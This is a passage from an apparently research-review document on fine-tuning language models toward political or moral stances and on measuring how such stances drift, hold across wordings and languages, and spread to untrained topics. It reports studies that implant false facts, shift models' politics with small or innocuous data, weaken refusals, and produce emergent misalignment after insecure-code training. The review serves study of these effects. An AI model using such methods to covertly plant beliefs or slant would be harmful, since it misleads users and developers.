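Researchers disagree about how openly the training documents should argue. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated documents on animal welfare from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 document types. The documents presented welfare as something that competent institutions naturally consider, and never told the reader to care about animals. The researchers hoped this would stop the model from merely copying slogans. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested how ten features of writing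 in the training data affected a small Llama model. They found that assertive certainty and explicit moral vocabulary both strengthened its preference for reasoning that favours animal welfare. The two results don't strictly conflict, because neither experiment compared the two styles of document directly.

Evidence is mixed on whether appeals to authority make training more effective. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who taught a value to a model with 8 billion weights, found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. Slocum and colleagues, who taught facts to a model with 70 billion weights, found that it made little difference whether the people and institutions in a document were famous, fictional or absent. The difference in what was taught or in model size could explain the disagreement.

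*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damage to a model's capabilities and to the coherence of its preferences among the method's known limitations. Less coherent preferences are a particular problem for stance training because they could make the model's other opinions less stable.

Developers can also combine the methods. *It's Just a Small Weapon* starts with synthetic documents, continues with context distillation and ends with 60 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model being trained writes its own answers, and a judge model rewards those that follow the rules. The model has no example answers to copy, so it learns to give whatever answers the judge accepts.

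### When the stance changes

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, measures stances throughout training, not only at the end. The researchers saved copies of four pretrained models (Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion) at regular intervals as they trained them further. They tested each copy on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They drew the questions from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, after filtering out purely factual ones. GPT-4o labeled the stances in the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its labels about 93% of the time on a sample of 25,000 answers.

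They report two quantities for each topic and each stance (support, neutral or oppose):

drift magnitude = share of answers with that stance at the end − share at the start

drift time = training steps until the share comes close to its peak or low point / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value. A drift magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means that a share rose by 38 percentage points over the training stage and came close to its peak in the first 9% of that stage.

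Those figures are for neutral answers on immigration after the smaller Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The datasets explain much of the contrast. Among examples on the topics tested, about 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

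Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers. A model trained on such examples may score as neutral because it has learned to decline to answer.

A change early in the run may still have taken many examples. According to the published settings, the WildChat run had about 6,000 steps of 128 examples each, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps. A drift time of 0.09 is therefore roughly the first copy they could test, so the stance may have changed sooner. By that point, the model had been trained on about 64,000 examples, far more than most light fine-tuning uses. These were also pretrained models learning to be assistants for the first time, and a finished assistant with an established stance could respond differently to fine-tuning.

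Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This supports the emphasis on supervised training, though the team warned against assuming the same of other model families.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two popular preference datasets, each with 60,908 pairs. On one dataset, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, though most other shifts were smaller. Their conclusion that these datasets changed stances little or not at all is therefore slightly too strong. But they argue convincingly that the effect was limited because, in most pairs, the better and worse answers took similar stances and differed in style, tone or length.

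### Pairs that disagree

To test this explanation, the researchers widened what they call the value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model answer each prompt twice, once in support and once in opposition. They labelled the supportive answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other. The table shows how much the share of answers with the favoured stance changed in the smaller Llama after WildChat training.

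| Method | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Abortion, support favoured | Abortion, opposition favoured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO can clearly install a stance when the two responses in each training pair disagree. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it amplifies stances the model already leans toward and moves the model only part of the way toward others. Their smaller Qwen model's results on immigration fit this conclusion, since the model shifted by 0.56 toward support and 0.16 toward opposition. The Llama results on abortion don't fit it, because the model moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support.

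The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a larger penalty reduced the drift. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains toward a fixed margin between them. The researchers think it largely stops changing the model once it reaches that margin. However, the paper gives two drift times for SimPO's shift toward support on immigration, 0.34 in the text and 1.00 in the full results, so it's unclear whether the shift had levelled off.

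The training settings may matter as much as the objectives. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Each method used its recommended settings, which is sensible for comparing typical use, but the table can't isolate the effect of the objective.

PPO did not always shift opinions less than DPO. In the results for the Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. But the paper reports identical shifts for a Qwen model, so at least one of the two sets is probably a mistake. The paper also says that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the starting model, whereas the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues implies the reverse, so a developer who wants to limit drift should test several values of β.

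### How light is light?

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 toward chosen political regions. The right-leaning version learned from 31,848 snippets, which counted as a modest amount of data for this purpose in early 2024. They included articles from *National Review*, excerpts from writers such as Thomas Sowell, and machine-written conservative answers. The left-leaning version learned from similar left-leaning material, and the third learned to reconcile the two positions. On 11 political orientation tests, the first two versions moved in the intended directions and the third ended up nearer the centre.

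The tests show which stances the models expressed after training, but little about how stable those stances were. Later studies used much less data. Chen and colleagues shifted models' stances with 100 examples, and Graham and colleagues used as few as 50.

| Work | Training material | Examples | Tokens, where reported |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Graham and colleagues | Workplace advice | 50 | |
| Chen and colleagues | Partisan answers, smallest set | 100 | |
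| Graham and colleagues | Economics answers | 200 | |
| Chen and colleagues | Partisan answers, main sets | about 1,000 | |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents on animal welfare | about 3,000 | 5.1 million |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Pairs that disagree | 9,453 | |
| Rozado | Reconciling texts | 14,293 | 17.1 million |
| Rozado | Right-leaning texts | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| Rozado | Left-leaning texts | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
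| Slocum and colleagues | Documents on one false fact | 40,000 | 20 million |

The number of examples is a poor guide to the amount of training. Rozado's reconciling model was trained on fewer than half as many snippets as his right-leaning model, but on two and a half times as many tokens.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared training on documents with training on questions and answers. Documents did better at first, but the advantage disappeared with further training. The document model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), because only the answers counted toward the loss in the question-and-answer model, and they averaged 74 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that they compared whole training procedures, so the result can't show that documents are better per token.

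Slocum and colleagues used a dataset 200 times as large as Graham and colleagues did, but only about six times as many weight updates. Graham and colleagues went through their 200 economics examples four times, one at a time, which makes 800 updates. Slocum and colleagues went through 40,000 documents once, in batches of eight, which makes about 5,000. Repetition can also replace some of the variety in the documents. With the number of updates held fixed, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening the effect for the more plausible facts, though not for absurd ones.

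The share of the data that expresses the stance also matters. With DPO, 9,453 pairs of responses that disagreed about abortion and other topics moved answers on abortion far more than 60,908 ordinary pairs did. A fine-tune with few examples can still train a stance heavily, so a study should also report the number of tokens that count toward the loss, the number of passes and updates, and how much of the data expresses the stance.

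### What success on the trained questions proves

Suppose the company asks the chatbot its 200 training questions again, and the chatbot supports the charge every time. This shows that the training worked, because training rewarded exactly those answers. A lookup table of the 200 answers would do just as well, even though it couldn't answer any other question.

The company could hold back 40 questions from training and test the chatbot on those. This would rule out pure memorisation. But if the same model wrote all 200 questions in the same style, a stock phrase about scarce road space might still fit every one.

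Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 40,000 texts, varying how many different prompts they used to generate each set. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the implanted fact, but it made a large difference on tests where the model had to use the fact for something else. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one such test was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Two models could therefore give the same direct answers even though only one applied the fact elsewhere. The experiment used facts, but a stance could easily have the same problem, because the training objectives are the same.

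Drift magnitude has the same limitation because it also comes from direct questions. Those questions must still come first, because centrality and retention are both calculated by dividing by the shift measured with them.

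## Whether the stance holds across wordings, answer formats and languages

Language models change some of their answers when a question is reworded, even if nobody has trained them toward a stance. Any test of the transport company's chatbot therefore needs to find a shift larger than this variation. If rewording a question moves the starting model's answers as far as the training did, comparing answers to one wording before training and another wording after can't show that the training worked.

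### How much models vary without stance training

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave the Political Compass Test to 14 early models and trained two of them further on partisan news and Reddit posts. The scores generally moved in the expected direction, but most shifts were small. Training on news articles changed the scores of one model, RoBERTa, by an average of about 0.6 points on each axis, which runs from −10 to +10.

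Newer models can move that far when only the language of the test changes. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 300 prompt set-ups per condition that varied the instructions, answer labels, option order and language. Switching among the 14 languages often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The two sets of models are too different to compare exactly, but a shift of 0.6 is clearly not far above the noise.

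Small changes of wording can also change a model's stated opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) put the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test to two models in ten nearly identical wordings. Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The temperature was zero, so the wording probably caused these reversals.

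Recent large models are more consistent. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, using three paraphrases of each question. Every model still reversed its stance on at least one issue. Mistral reversed on 11 and GPT-5 on only one. The researchers collected one answer per paraphrase at a temperature of 0.9, so some reversals may be due to chance rather than wording.

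The order of the options also affects a model's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was similar whether the researchers gave the model a persona in the prompt or used versions fine-tuned to represent particular groups. They think the effect comes from the underlying model, which would mean that fine-tuning did not remove it.

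Models also answer differently when they use their own words instead of choosing from fixed options. Most of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues first tested rarely picked one of the four options unless the prompt forced them to, and typically replied that an AI has no personal opinions. Some gave usable answers when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The researchers also asked two models to write something like a blog post with a clear stance. In this format, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

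Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, found similar gaps between formats in 156,240 answers from six models. Llama 3 tended to agree with statements when given multiple-choice options, but to disagree or stay neutral when answering in its own words. The models also repeated similar justifications even when their stances differed, so these justifications are a poor guide to a model's stance.

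The switches all went one way, so the multiple-choice format may encourage agreement regardless of the statement. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) tested for this in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* by asking about each statement and its negation. A model that agrees both that abortions should be legal and that they should not be legal has a tendency to agree rather than an opinion on abortion. This tendency varied substantially in strength between models, but it usually mattered less than their default stance on the topic.

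The effect of language depends on the subject. The issues Alali and colleagues studied included seven disputes between countries with different languages, such as Greece and Türkiye's dispute over islands in the Aegean. The models' stances on these disputes reversed between languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish. Text in each language probably tends to favour that country's position, so the model has different arguments to imitate in each language.

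### How noise can hide or imitate a shift

The answers in these results can vary because of sampling, wording or format. Sampling makes answers differ even when the prompt is the same. A change in wording rephrases the question without changing its meaning, and a change in format alters how the model has to answer, for example with a letter or a paragraph.

In an invented example, the company tests its chatbot with three wordings, and every answer either supports or opposes the congestion charge. The table shows the percentage of answers in support.

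| Wording | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do you support a congestion charge? | 40% | 60% |
| Is a congestion charge a good idea? | 20% | 40% |
| Should drivers pay to enter the centre? | 0% | 20% |

Training raised support by 20 percentage points under every wording. But if the company used the first wording before training and the second afterwards, it would see 40% both times and conclude that nothing had changed. If it used the third wording before and the first afterwards, the shift would look three times as large as it was.

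Debevc and colleagues separate sampling from the effects of the prompt with the law of total variance:

Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

C is the score and s is the prompt set-up. The first term is the variation among answers to the same prompt, averaged over all the prompts. The second is the variation between the prompts' average answers. With support counted as 1 and opposition as 0, the terms for the chatbot before training are about 0.133 and 0.027, so sampling accounts for five-sixths of the variance. Collecting more answers to the same question reduces the sampling error but not the 20-point gaps between wordings, and measuring those gaps requires testing more wordings.

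Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem either. Before training, the chatbot would oppose the charge every time under all three wordings. Afterwards, it would support the charge every time under the first wording and never under the other two. A uniform shift of 20 points would therefore look like a complete reversal under one wording and no effect under the others. Similarly, Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in the four largest models they tested left total variation roughly the same, but more of it came from small changes to the prompt.

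Using the same wordings before and after training would reveal the shift in this example, but real training may not affect every wording equally. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found, across 2,693 test results from original and fine-tuned models, that the measured effect of fine-tuning depended partly on the prompt. An average over many wordings can therefore hide a stance that appears under only a few of them.

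The answer format can also make a stance appear to change when it hasn't. If the company trains the chatbot on multiple-choice questions where the answer in favour of the charge is always A, the chatbot may learn to support the charge, or it may just learn to choose A.

| Model | Support when "support" is A | Support when "support" is B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
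| Learned the stance | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Learned the letter | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If "support" is always A in the test as well, the last two models look identical. Averaging over both orders, a common correction, separates them but still makes the model that learned the letter look more supportive than before, when it has actually gone from opposing the charge to ignoring what the options mean. Reporting the two orders separately shows this.

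On the Political Compass Test, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis, which looks quite authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues averaged scores over four arrangements of labels and options, which moves a model that always picks the first option to the centre. Their smallest model, with one billion weights, scored close to the centre, but its individual answers leaned in a consistent direction no more often than chance. They warn against calling a model with this pattern of answers centrist.

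Fine-tuning can bias a model toward words as well as letters. Graham and colleagues asked their politically trained models to choose between directions. Before this training, the model chose starboard, the right side of a ship, over port 47% of the time. Versions trained on right-leaning answers chose it 58% to 62% of the time, and versions trained on left-leaning answers chose it 35% to 47% of the time. Choices between east and west, which have no link with politics, stayed at about 50%. Asking a fine-tuned model whether it is on the left or the right therefore partly tests its associations with those words.

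### Training in English, testing in five languages

If fine-tuning has only taught a model an English phrase, its new stance should disappear when someone asks in French. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran this kind of test in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. They presented each statement in 72 combinations of wording and template, and sampled 30 answers to each combination at a temperature of 1.

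In one study, researchers first screened 15 models for consistency. One of their checks was whether a model's stance reversed when they negated the statement. Only six models passed at least half of the checks on average, and those six showed few differences between languages.

Weeber and colleagues then used DPO to train two of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi 3.5, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They presented 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements with both orders of the answer options, which gave 20,000 training pairs. For the left-leaning version, they marked agreement with left-leaning statements and disagreement with right-leaning ones as the preferred answers. They did the reverse for the right-leaning version. A model could not satisfy this training by always agreeing or always choosing the first option, so those habits can't easily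 explain the results.

On most policy issues, the answers in all five languages moved in the trained direction. The only significant difference reported between languages was in the right-trained Llama's answers on expanding the welfare state. This consistency is good evidence that the training changed something the languages share, rather than a set of English phrases. But all five are Western languages with plenty of training data, and the statements covered general policy. A stance on the Aegean islands trained in English might not carry over as evenly to Greek and Turkish.

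Training toward the right had a much stronger effect than training toward the left. Weeber and colleagues attribute this to the models already leaning left, which left them further to move to the right. The difference therefore doesn't show that right-leaning opinions are easier to train or more stable afterwards.

More answers were also unusable after training. The share that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 99% to 96% in English and from 98% to 87% in French. The researchers suggest that models trained only in English may have answered some French prompts in English, though refusals and mixed answers are also possible. The figures before and after training cover different sets of models, so they don't measure its effect precisely. The drop is still a reason to report unusable answers, because a score based only on the clear answers leaves them out.

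### Whether the stance appears in free text

Weeber and colleagues also asked the models for short opinionated texts on opposing policies, such as privatisation and public ownership. Another model judged the stance of each text. The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-trained models the least, but almost all the models still leaned left.

The researchers take the ordering as confirmation that their main result isn't an artefact of the closed questions. It does show that some of the shift carried over to the models' writing. But the main test used the same question templates as the training, so it favoured the format the models had practised. The right-trained models had learned to express right-wing views more thoroughly in questionnaire answers than in writing, so the questionnaire is a misleading guide to the articles they produce.

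*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between formats. Jo trained the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with one billion weights, to match the spread of Americans' answers in OpinionQA rather than a single stance. For example, 54% of respondents to one question called more spending on education a top priority, so training pushed the probability of the matching letter, A, toward 0.54. The loss was computed only on the answer letter.

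On questions held back from training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Jo also trained versions of the model on one topic at a time and tested them on seven others. The match with the public's answers improved for nearly every pair of topics, especially when the model learned from questions about politics or COVID-19 and answered questions about trust in institutions.

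Part of this improvement may have little to do with opinions. Jo found that raising the temperature of the original model, which spreads its probability more evenly over the options, cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, about half of the gain from fine-tuning. The original model was overconfident compared with a divided public, so any training that made it less confident would improve the match, even on topics absent from the training data. The experiment on separate topics didn't include this comparison.

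Jo then asked both the original and the fine-tuned model eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and drew 100 answers to each question from each model. Jo found no discernible difference between the two models' answers, but could have missed a small shift, because only two of the questions concerned policy and Jo looked for general trends rather than scoring each answer. Training on about a thousand survey questions had clearly changed how the model filled in a survey, but it had no visible effect on what the model wrote about the same kinds of issue.

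The training also seems to have damaged the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model gave fewer correct answers in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports, and its probabilities were more spread out. Jo hypothesizes that training on answer letters made the model worse at choosing letters in general. Lower confidence alone can't explain the drop in correct answers, because flattening the probabilities uniformly wouldn't change which letter is most likely.

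A second experiment fits this hypothesis. When Jo trained the same model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its MMLU results improved. But those answers contain more everyday knowledge than opinion surveys do, so the two experiments differ in content as well as format. A better test would be to ask the survey-trained model the same exam questions without answer letters. If it did as well as the original model, it would have lost its skill at answering by letter rather than its knowledge.

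### Three measures of certainty

Certainty can mean the consistency of a model's answers (which the entropy formula measures), the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, or the confidence it states when asked. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses a version of each.

Consistency and token probability are the same for a one-token answer to a single prompt at temperature 1, because the token's probability is how often the model will produce it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) calculates certainty from the probabilities of "for" and "against" when a model votes on real parliamentary motions. OpenAI's GPT models scored close to the maximum of 1, while several small open models were less certain. A score near 1 means the model would almost always repeat its vote on that prompt, but it might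 still vote the other way on a paraphrase.

Stated confidence can differ from both. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found it less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Yet studies that compare the two disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers. Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked two models in several equivalent ways how confident they were in fixed answers to factual questions. Depending on the model and prompt, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 because of the wording alone.

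A contested opinion has no agreed answer, so researchers can't check a model's certainty about it as they would on factual questions, by counting how often confident answers are correct. A measure of that certainty is useful only if it predicts something else, such as whether the opinion survives an argument. Brockers and colleagues describe an opinion by the average score and entropy of the answers, and provide some early evidence that entropy is predictive. They found that higher entropy predicted more variable shifts during a discussion between two models, which doesn't mean that the less certain models moved further on average.

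Fine-tuning can make a model more or less certain of its political answers, even when the training isn't about politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the original model put more than 95% of its probability on one number in eight of nine political questions. After fine-tuning, the probabilities were more spread out. One fine-tuned version rated gay marriage 1 out of 9, but its follow-up replies were inconsistent in a way the score didn't show. In one reply it confirmed that it was opposed, and in another it called marriage equality "a basic human right".

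*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite change. When GPT-4o answered in various personas, 19% of its answers were at the two ends of a rating scale before it was trained to write insecure code, and 73% were afterward. The answers became more extreme, but not necessarily more certain. A control version trained on secure code reached 48%, so more than half of the increase may have come from fine-tuning on any code, secure or not. A study of stance training needs a similar control, trained on neutral text in the same format, before it can attribute a change in certainty to the stance.

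No published study appears to measure entropy, token probability and stated confidence together before and after stance training. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) records two of these, stated confidence and token probability, but while models debate.

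## How far a stance trained on one topic spreads to others

A stance can hold under every wording and in several languages, and still cover only one topic. It spreads when training also shifts the model's opinions on topics absent from the training data. The transport company, for example, trained its chatbot only on congestion charges. If the chatbot now also favours carbon taxes and argues against new motorways, its stance has spread to those topics.

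Some spread would be unsurprising, because models learn from human writing which opinions tend to go together. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics, and could predict some of a person's attitudes from others. Converse called this kind of predictability static constraint. The result doesn't show whether changing one of a model's own stated opinions changes the rest. Researchers have to test that by training a model on one topic and asking it about others.

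### Six topics, trained one at a time

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a dataset called IdeoINST. It contains about 6,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning answers on six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. The researchers started with Pew survey questions and used GPT-4 to write more, discarding any that closely resembled an earlier one.

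The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic and one direction at a time, using up to about 1,000 examples, then tested each fine-tuned model on all six topics. To keep the topics apart, they removed training questions that touched on any of the other five. Scores run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), so the largest possible shift is 2. The shifts in the table are averages over all six training topics.

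| Model and training | Shift on the trained topic | Shift on untrained topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, left | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, right | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, left | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, right | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Of the 120 combinations of a trained model and an untrained topic, 117 moved in the trained direction. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 went from −0.52 to +0.35 on science. The three exceptions all involved Llama trained on right-leaning answers. Training on immigration moved its answers on guns 0.20 to the left and its answers on science slightly to the left. Training on guns did not move its answers on immigration.

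The leftward shifts are smaller mainly because both models already leaned left. Starting positions also explain much of the variation between topics. Llama began at −0.66 or lower on the economy, gender and race, but close to zero on guns, immigration and science. When it was trained on right-leaning answers to other topics, its positions on the economy, gender and race moved by 0.74 to 1.03 on average, while those on guns, immigration and science moved by only 0.10 to 0.30. After left-leaning training, guns, immigration and science moved more. A large shift on race therefore doesn't show that race is closely tied to the other topics, because it may only reflect how far left the model started.

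Guns and science are a fairer comparison, because Llama started near zero on both. Training on right-leaning science answers moved its stance on guns by 0.46, while training on right-leaning gun answers moved its stance on science by 0.01. Science therefore looks more central than guns by the centrality test that trains on each topic in turn. But the right-leaning science data was unusual. GPT-4 labelled only 35% of those answers as right-leaning and 64% as neutral, and training on them moved Llama's stance on science by just 0.34. Its stance on the other five topics moved twice as far on average, which gives a centrality ratio of about 2. A ratio that high probably reflects how hard it is to see a political lean in an answer about science more than how central science is.

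Chen and colleagues trained Llama on answers about gender and sexuality to see how few examples would shift its answers on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning examples, its scores on the economy and race approached −1, and its score on immigration fell to about −0.7. With 100 right-leaning examples, its scores on the economy and race moved well to the right, but its score on immigration barely changed and moved only slowly as the researchers added more examples.

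They also mixed 1,000 slanted examples into the 52,000 general ones of the Alpaca dataset, so about 2% of the training data was slanted. The model's stance on the other topics still shifted substantially. Because the number of slanted examples stayed the same, this shows that a small proportion can be enough when the absolute number is large. Training on Alpaca alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so the general examples were not a fully neutral background.

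Chen and colleagues also used the Political Compass Test to check whether learned phrasing explained the spread, and found similar results. Whatever the training topic, left-trained models moved toward the test's libertarian left and right-trained models toward its authoritarian right. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the answers in place of GPT-4, right-trained versions of GPT-3.5 had moved right by 0.63 to 0.89, but right-trained versions of Llama had moved by only 0.03 to 0.34. Learned phrasing could therefore still explain part of Llama's rightward spread.

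The size of all these shifts also depends on the test prompt, which asked for a response "that reflects a distinct political ideology", with right, left and neutral as the options. The scores therefore partly measure which side a model picks when told to pick one. A user who asks an ordinary question might see much less of the slant.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 shifted furthest among four models of different sizes, and concluded that larger models are easier to shift. But GPT-3.5 also differs from the others in its training data and in how OpenAI fine-tunes it. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 generally shifted less than the 7-billion-weight version, which the researchers attributed to the larger version's stronger initial lean to the left.

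### From tax policy to criminal justice

The answers in IdeoINST are deliberately partisan on guns, race and immigration. Graham and colleagues asked whether a stance trained on much milder material would also spread to other topics. They wrote 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The right-leaning answers stress incentives and the costs of intervention, and the left-leaning ones stress inequality and redistribution. All the answers are factually defensible, pass content moderation and are only about economics.

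The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked all three copies about ten other areas, including criminal justice, the environment, medicine and cultural taste. A judge model, also GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is:

Δₖ(p) = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the starting model

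A negative shift is a move to the right, though Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign. **Breadth** is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

Both slanted models shifted significantly in all ten categories, by an average of −0.19 for the right-trained model and +0.17 for the left-trained one. The shifts were −0.32 and +0.20 on criminal justice, −0.25 and +0.17 on the environment, and −0.13 and +0.20 on cultural taste. On economics questions held back from training, each model shifted by about 0.25, so the shift on untrained topics was on average roughly 70% as large as on the trained one. Answers about everyday subjects such as holidays and food also shifted, but answers to questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

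This scale is half as long as Chen and colleagues', so a shift of 0.19 corresponds to 0.38 on theirs. That is still far less than the 1.2 by which GPT-3.5 moved on untrained topics after right-leaning training. The smaller shift is unsurprising, since the training answers were milder and the test questions didn't ask for an ideology.

The balanced model, an important control, also moved right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1. The model may also have just become more neutral, since its score on the held-back economics questions fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact middle of the scale. If any training on even-handed economics pulls answers toward the middle, then about a quarter of the right-trained model's shift did not come from right-leaning content, and the left-trained model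 moved further than its score shows.

Training answers with no policy content had similar effects. The researchers trained another two models on answers to 100 questions about music, one in the voice of a conservative country fan and the other in the voice of a progressive listener to pop and hip-hop. The country fan model moved right by about 0.3 on criminal justice, the environment and education. A model trained on answers expressing a snobbish taste for classical music shifted less consistently, moving right on personal relationships but left on the environment. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions, written like a consultant's advice on diversity and inclusion, shifted a model left by 0.15, almost as much as training on left-leaning economics answers did. A company could easily train on such data without meaning to change its model's political views.

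When asked open questions about ethnic groups, immigrants and similar subjects, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, according to the judge. The starting model and the balanced one never did. On a separate set of prompts, many of which pushed for extreme right-wing views, the balanced and right-trained models both scored 0.28, while the starting model scored 0.09. Fine-tuning of any kind may weaken a model's refusals under pressure, so the open questions are better evidence of the slanted data's effect.

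### What prompting could already do

A model that knows which opinions go together might not need any training to carry a stance from one topic to another. Graham and colleagues therefore gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting, and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. **Amplification** is the gap between the two methods:

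amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On economics, prompting reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On the other topics, it did so only with left-leaning examples. These moved the model by +0.15 on average, about three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning, and the two methods had practically equal effects in three of the ten categories. Right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.01, compared with about −0.20 after fine-tuning, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly to the left.

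The paper's summary, that prompting reveals the direction of the spread and fine-tuning intensifies it, fits the left-leaning data well but not the right-leaning data, where prompting produced hardly any spread. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so following a few left-leaning examples required little change, while five right-leaning examples were too few to shift its usual answers outside economics. The researchers repeated the test with five random draws of examples, so an unlucky selection can't explain the difference.

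### Results without a judge

GPT-4.1 had judged its own fine-tuned copies, so Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison in two ways that need no judge. The first turned the test into 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option. The left-trained model chose the left-coded option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-trained model 23%. On criminal justice, the figures were 100%, 95% and 26%.

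They also gave the models the OpinionQA survey and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans. The starting model was closer to Democrats by 0.05. This gap shrank to 0.01 after right-leaning training and grew to 0.07 after left-leaning training, which supports the main result. However, the right-trained model moved closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats, and the left-trained model moved away from both, but more so from Republicans.

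The survey results also suggest that the stance spreads less evenly than the judge's scores imply. The gap differed between the left-trained and right-trained models by 0.11 to 0.24 on guns, the economy and family life, but by 0.02 or less on six of the fifteen surveys, including those on race, automation and trust in science. The judge, however, had found clear shifts in both directions on science and technology. The survey uses different questions and allows only fixed answers, so a slant that shows in a paragraph about science may not change which option the model selects.

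### What makes the spread weaker

Graham and colleagues varied the style of the economics data, its dilution and the model. The table gives the average shift on untrained topics.

| Training | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
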